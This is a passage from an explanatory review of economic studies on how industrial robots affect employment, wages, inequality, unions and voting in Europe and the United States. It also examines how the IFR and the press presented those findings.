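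In the year plants adopted robots, their employment was about 5% higher than it would have been had it followed the trend at other plants. Deng and colleagues warn that rising demand at the adopting plants may have inflated this figure. They put more trust in the results on which workers joined and left.

These results fit the idea that robots take over routine work. Routine manual tasks make up 28% of simple manual workers' tasks, compared with 11% for technicians and engineers and 10% for managers. One year after adoption, plants employed about 8% more technicians and engineers and 10% more managers, while the number of simple manual workers had hardly changed. No occupation or age group shrank significantly. With only 116 adopters, however, the estimate for simple manual workers is also compatible with a loss of almost 10%.

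The number of jobs can stay stable while many workers come and go. Hiring of simple manual workers rose by about 22% in the year of adoption, and departures rose by about 16% that year and 18% the next. The figures for departures are significant only at the 10% level. Many of these jobs seem to have gone to different people.

The number of workers aged 20 to 34 rose by about 12% in the year of adoption and 14% a year later, but it had already risen by about 8% in the year before adoption. Routine tasks make up about 19% of the work in every age group, so robots should displace young and old workers to the same extent. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difference comes from the reinstatement effect, because young workers learn new tasks more easily and have longer to benefit from training. They inferred this from who was employed, since they did not observe the new tasks.

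The paper is inconsistent about departures. Its introduction attributes the growth in employment to more hiring with "unchanged worker attrition", but also mentions a sharp increase in departures among middle-aged and older workers. The appendix tables show that departures did rise:

| Change relative to plants without robots | Aged 20–34 | Aged 35–54 | Aged 55–65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hires, year of adoption | +24%* | +28%* | +14% |
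| Departures, year of adoption | 0% | +14% | +9% |
| Departures, one year later | +4% | +20%* | +16% |

An asterisk again marks significance at the 5% level, and the later figure for the oldest group is significant at the 10% level. Hiring rose just as much for middle-aged workers as for young workers, although Deng and colleagues emphasise the young. The clearer difference is that more of the middle-aged left. Their departures were already somewhat higher in the year before adoption, which could mean that plants had begun to reorganise or that there was another cause.

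Plants that adopt robots employ more young workers, which seems to conflict with Dauth and colleagues' finding that factories in exposed regions hired fewer people starting their careers. Deng and colleagues point out that exposed regions and industries also contain factories without robots. If those factories lose business to adopters and stop recruiting, hiring of young people can fall in the region while it rises at the adopters.

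As support, they note that the number of young workers fell by about 4% at the plants without robots. But the number of workers aged 55 to 65 at those plants rose by more than a fifth, so the decline may reflect an ageing workforce. A better test would be whether youth hiring fell most at plants whose direct competitors had adopted robots.

### Import records or survey answers

The Dutch and German studies differ on how to identify firms that use robots. Deng and colleagues object to import data because many importers resell the robots. A firm that buys from such a dealer is counted as having none, so the comparison group includes some robot users. Like the IFR's delivery counts, import records also show purchases rather than the number of robots in use. In Germany, which makes its own robots, many purchases would not appear in import data.

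Acemoglu and colleagues answer some of these points for the Netherlands. The country makes hardly any robots, and companies that import them for resale are probably wholesalers, which the sample excludes. Leaving out firms that re-export robots did not change the results. Firms that trade less than €1.2 million a year within the EU need not report product codes for that trade, but most adopters are large enough to exceed this threshold. They also argue that trade records avoid the recall errors found in surveys. The German plants had to recall up to five years of robot use.

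Dutch factories that bought robots from a dealer in the Netherlands count as non-adopters, which would tend to make the measured effects too small. The import records also start in 2009, so a firm that had used robots for years looks like a new adopter when it next imports one. The threshold for adoption is only about €2,500 of imports, although other cut-offs gave very similar results.

The survey is better for identifying a plant's first robots, because Deng and colleagues could exclude plants that already had some in 2014. The Dutch data cover more adopters over a longer period and include wages, which the German study does not examine. Both studies still found that adopters grew by 4% to 5% and that people in less routine jobs fared better.

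### Pay in Norway and works councils in Germany

Evidence from Norway also points to wider pay gaps. In *How Robots Change Within-Firm Wage Inequality* (IZA paper 13605), Barth, Roed and colleagues (2020) matched Norwegian manufacturing workers to firms that had introduced robots. Robots raised the pay of high-skilled workers relative to low-skilled workers in the same firm, and managers gained more than professionals or staff in science and engineering. In a later journal article, *Winners and losers when firms robotize*, Barth, Røed and colleagues (2026) found that wages fell for skilled blue-collar workers with a vocational degree.

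Worker representation may affect which workers lose out when firms adopt robots. Dauth and colleagues had suggested that strong representation helped German factory workers keep their jobs, but they could only compare regions. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025), in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, compared individual plants with and without a works council. When a plant adopted robots, existing workers were less likely to leave or lose their jobs if it had a council. The difference was smaller when labour was scarce, presumably because employers then want to keep their staff anyway. Older workers benefited most, which matters because they find it harder to get a new job and seem to leave more often after robots are adopted.

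Schlenker, of the Mannheim research institute ZEW, said in its summary *Technologisation* that robots lower the wages of blue-collar workers in easily automated jobs by about 3.5%, and that works councils prevent this. Findeisen and colleagues also found smaller earnings gains for workers outside production, so those workers bear part of the cost.

Plants with works councils were no slower to adopt robots than other plants, even though their employers may have to negotiate over them. They also bought better robots, and their productivity grew faster afterwards. According to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2025), a foundation close to the German trade unions, the share of staff in training is normally about 5 percentage points higher at plants with a council, and the gap temporarily widened to 14.5 points when plants introduced robots. However, employees choose whether to elect a council, so these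 plants may differ in other ways, such as how well managers and staff already cooperate.

### Slovakia: effects near zero

Slovakia makes more cars per person than any other country, so robots should have visible effects there. Bělín (2026), in *Engines of Change*, a working paper from the Prague institute CERGE-EI, used social security records of nearly all Slovak employment contracts from 2004 to 2022. He used robot numbers in eight countries outside Europe, including China, Japan and the United States, as an instrument for robot numbers in Slovakia.

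He found very small effects. The increase in robots between 2011 and 2019 explains about 0.8% of the average wage in 2019, and the wage effects in the periods before and after are smaller and not significant. Dismissals rose slightly with robots between 2004 and 2010, but there was no clear effect after that. Estimates by occupation, from a separate survey of earnings, were also close to zero for wages and job separations. The estimates for employment in each occupation were much less precise, so larger losses or gains are harder to rule out.

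Bělín attributes the results to higher productivity at firms with robots, which created new jobs, but his regressions cover only wages, separations and employment. He also did not know which firms had robots. His main measure assigns every firm its industry's robot density, so it groups adopters with rivals that lose sales to them. If Slovak adopters gained workers and their rivals lost them, as happened in the Netherlands, the two effects could largely cancel out in his estimates.

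Bělín used firms' research and development tax credits as a stand-in for robots to get closer to individual firms, and again found a wage effect near zero, at 0.05%. But firms claim these credits for many kinds of research, and the credits are only moderately correlated with robot numbers across industries.

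## How the findings were used in the debate on automation

Few people outside economics read discussion papers. Most learn about the results from summaries, newspapers and interest groups' position papers, which have little space to explain an estimate's limits.

### "Without killing jobs?"

On 31 March 2015, IZA publicised Graetz and Michaels's *Robots at Work* under the headline "Robots at work: Boosting productivity without killing jobs?" In its German summary, the institute credited robots with more than a tenth of GDP growth and about a sixth of productivity growth. It reported no detectable job losses overall, but signs of fewer hours and lower pay for workers with low or middle qualifications.

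Most of this matches the paper, except for the point about pay. In their abstract, Graetz and Michaels mention only fewer hours for these workers. The question mark was justified because the estimate for total hours was imprecise.

In their own summary, *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?*, Graetz and Michaels (2015) wrote that fears of large-scale job destruction "have not materialized". Their data covered 14 industries, which was not enough to settle the question for the whole economy. They added that robots seemed to have reduced employment among low- and middle-skilled workers.

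### The robot industry's 10%

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), which represents the robot industry and also counts its deliveries, later used the growth estimate to argue for promoting robots. In its August 2026 position paper, *The Impact of Robots*, it calls for national robotics strategies and, citing Graetz and Michaels, attributes "roughly 10%" of GDP growth in advanced economies to robots.

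The arithmetic is correct. Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added 0.37 percentage points a year to growth, or about 12% of the average GDP growth of 3.14% a year in their 17 countries. With the 0.25 points that Bekhtiar and colleagues estimated, the share would be about 8%. But the data end in 2007, while the IFR writes in the present tense. Robots have multiplied since then and growth has slowed, so the share today could be quite different.

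The IFR gets other details wrong. It describes the sample as "17 European nations", although the sample includes the United States, South Korea and Australia. It also claims that robots matched the productivity gains from steam power in a quarter of the time, but only the yearly rates match. Steam kept up that rate for 60 years and robots for 14, so the total gain from robots was about a quarter as large.

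Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, pooled more than 1,800 estimates from 85 studies and concluded that robots had so far raised productivity slightly at best. He also found strong evidence of publication bias towards positive results, which makes robots look more productive in the published studies than they are. The IFR calls earlier findings on productivity "predominantly positive" and does not list his study among its references. Schneider works at the machinery association VDMA, whose service company publishes the IFR's statistics, so his employer's interests are unlikely to explain his sceptical result.

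The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) claims that automation created over 10 million jobs in the European Union between 1999 and 2010. That figure covers automation in general, not just robots, and comes from a 2016 draft that Gregory, Salomons and Zierahn later revised as IZA paper 12063. The IFR also cites Deng and colleagues for a 24% rise in hiring at German plants that adopt robots, and says the growth was concentrated in highly skilled jobs. In the IZA version of that study, hiring of simple manual workers rose almost as much, and departures also rose.

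The IFR expects much the same effect on employment from robots that use artificial intelligence. It gives no estimate to support this, and the newest robots in Graetz and Michaels's data date from 2007.

### Job killers in America but not in Germany

American newspapers were much more pessimistic. In Harvard Magazine's *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World*, the economist Richard Freeman collected headlines such as "Robots And Computers Could Take Half Our Jobs Within the Next 20 Years". That figure was a forecast by researchers in Oxford. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that robots eliminated about 400,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007, which is well under 1% of American employment.

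*Roboter sind bislang keine Job-Killer* (2017), an article in the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's newsletter, Böckler Impuls, also made Acemoglu and Restrepo's result sound more dramatic. It said that large numbers of American industrial workers had lost their jobs to automation. But the study compares areas, so it does not show how many workers lost a job and how many never got one, and many of the missing jobs were in local services rather than industry.

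The article was mainly about the German study by Dauth and colleagues, who called robots "keine Job-Killer" (no job killers) because new service jobs had made up for the lost factory jobs. But they held robots partly responsible for the fall in labour's share of national income over the previous twenty years. They said most employees earned less because of automation, while highly skilled workers and company owners gained.

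The 2021 version of the study did not support the claim about earnings. Graetz and Michaels found no significant effect on the labour share across their 17 countries, but the share fell at the Dutch firms that adopted robots. If robots do lower the labour share, employment can hold steady while workers get a smaller part of the gains.

Dauth and colleagues also credited German unions with preserving factory jobs. But Haapanala, Marx and Parolin, in *Robots and Unions* (IZA paper 15080), studied 28 advanced democracies between 1998 and 2019 and found that industrial employment fell more among young and less educated workers where unions were stronger. Both findings could be true if unions mainly protect people who already have jobs.

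### Do robots raise or lower pay?

The IFR heads one of its key findings "Robots' positive impact on wages". The 2017 account of the German study implied the opposite. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2025), in *Robots and wages*, combined 2,468 estimates from 55 papers and found an average effect close to zero and statistically insignificant. The IFR lists this meta-analysis among its references. Under its heading on wages, the IFR claims only that wages are higher in some occupations and that there is no negative effect overall.

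Publication bias could distort an average of published estimates. If journal editors prefer striking results, small and imprecise studies tend to appear only when they find large effects. Jurkat and colleagues found little sign of this in general, but among papers on the United States, negative results were more likely to be published. The published American evidence therefore probably makes the effects on workers look worse than they are.

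They attribute the differences between studies mainly to four choices that researchers make:

- which countries to include;
- which other influences on wages to control for;
- whether to compare workers, firms, industries or regions;
- which mathematical form to give the relationship between robots and wages.

Jurkat and colleagues found no economically significant effect for any group of countries or workers they examined. In *Robots vs. workers. Evidence from a meta-analysis*, Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2025) also found minimal average effects on wages and employment, but worse outcomes in the United States, in manufacturing and in middle-skilled occupations. They detected a bias towards negative wage results, and the average remained negligible after correcting for it.

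An average near zero can hide gains and losses that cancel out, as the widening pay gap inside Dutch firms suggests.

### Robots and the radical right

Some economists and political scientists suspected that people who lost out from automation would turn against established parties. In *We Were the Robots* (IZA paper 12485), Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) tested this with 83 parliamentary elections in 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016. They measured each region's robot exposure over the two years before an election and used robot growth in the other countries as the instrument.

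The study compared regions only within the same country and election, which removes national influences such as an unpopular government. A one-standard-deviation increase in robot exposure raised the radical right's vote share by 1.8 percentage points. That is a large effect for parties that averaged 5.7% of the vote, although the ordinary regression gives an estimate less than half as large. The comparison leaves out changes that affect a whole country, so it cannot show how much of the radical right's overall rise robots explain.

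A second analysis used survey answers from about 98,000 voters. Looking only at current jobs would make a former car worker who now cleans a restaurant seem unaffected by robots, so Anelli and colleagues estimated which occupations each person would probably have had in the early 1990s, based on age, sex, education and region. To measure each person's exposure, they combined the risk of automation in those occupations with the growth of robots in the person's country. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 percentage points, or by 1.3 points with another measure of automation risk.

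This individual measure is hard to separate from education. In any one election, robot growth is the same for everyone in a country, so exposure differs only by personal characteristics and region. People with less schooling may favour the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. Controls for occupational class and personal values reduced the larger estimate by about a quarter but did not eliminate it. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) report in the journal version, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, that the link also holds after controls for globalisation, hostility to immigrants and fear of losing status.

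TRT World's *How automation drives support for right-wing populism* (2021) presented robots as a "key driver" of right-wing populist parties' success. Stanig was more cautious in PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, describing automation as one of many causes. But the press had some basis for the stronger reading, since he and his co-authors had written in 2019 of a "strong role" for automation.

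### Fewer union members

The 2019 study found that left-wing parties did not gain from automation, even though they promised redistribution. Stanig suspected that part of the reason was the decline of trade unions, which had long tied factory workers to the left. Agnolin, Anelli and colleagues (2025), in *Robots Replacing Trade Unions* (IZA paper 17864), examined whether robots had contributed to that decline in 15 Western European countries between 2002 and 2018.

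Most of these countries publish no regional figures on union membership, so the researchers used surveys to estimate how likely each type of worker was to belong to a union, then used census data to count the workers of each type in a region. The resulting estimates closely matched separate regional figures for Norway, Finland and the United Kingdom. The researchers used falling computer prices and two measures of progress in computer chips as instruments for robot exposure, weighted by how replaceable the work was in each region's initial industries.

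One standard deviation more exposure to robots, or 17 robots per 100,000 workers, lowered union density (the share of employees in a union) by about 0.18 percentage points. This equals 34.4% of a standard deviation in union density, which is only about half a percentage point once the researchers remove lasting regional differences and national changes. For comparison, union density in these countries fell by about 0.38 points every year.

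In IZA World of Labor's *Robots, restructuring, and union retreat*, the researchers told a general audience that exposed regions had "experienced significant declines in union membership", but did not say how large the declines were. The declines are statistically significant, but many readers will take "significant" to mean large.

Robots did not seem to make workers leave their unions. Agnolin and colleagues found no clear fall in union density within the industries that adopted more robots, though their instruments are weak for that comparison. Instead, those industries, which had been more unionised to begin with, came to employ a smaller share of the workforce. Regions with more union members also gave fewer votes to the radical right, but Agnolin and colleagues did not test whether the loss of members caused by robots changed anyone's vote.

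### Who should own the robots?

Colantone sees some reason for optimism. He told Bocconi University that firms with robots tend to be successful, so they produce resources that governments could use for redistribution and for struggling regions.

Freeman (2014) proposed giving workers a share of the capital instead. He first made this case in *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World*, published on IZA World of Labor, the institute's website for policy advice, and IZA publicised a new version in May 2015. He argued that workers could benefit even from machines that replace them if they owned part of those machines. Otherwise, he said, workers would become "serfs working on behalf of the robots' overlords" (quoted in IZA, *Who owns the robots rules the world*, 2015).

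The studies of industrial robots test only part of this argument, because Freeman's *Who owns the robots rules the world*, published in IZA World of Labor, counts as a robot any machine that can substitute well for human work, including computers and artificial intelligence programs. The fall in the labour share at Dutch firms that automated supports his concern that owners may take most of the gains. But giving employees shares only in their own firm would miss many of the people who lose out, such as workers at Dutch firms whose competitors automated and young Germans whom factories never hired. Wider ownership across the economy, or redistribution through taxes, could reach them.

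### Minimum wages and robot adoption

Governments may also affect how fast firms automate. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford University and four co-authors studied this in a February 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, they used import records to identify robot adopters among about 240,000 American manufacturing firms between 1992 and 2021. They found that a 10% higher minimum wage was associated with an increase of about 8% in the likelihood of adopting robots.

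This increase is relative, so if 100 of 10,000 firms would otherwise have adopted robots, about 108 would do so after the rise. The researchers also compared firms in neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a state border, where economic conditions are similar but minimum wages differ. This gave an estimate of 8.4%, which makes it less likely that other differences between states explain the result.

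Lichtenberg combined this study with Brynjolfsson's earlier finding that employment had fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to artificial intelligence. He concluded that robots and AI were squeezing workers "from both ends". The robot study cannot support the claim about robots, because it measures only adoption and does not examine whether anyone lost a job or earned less. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do suggest retraining or help for small firms, but only in case robots displace workers.
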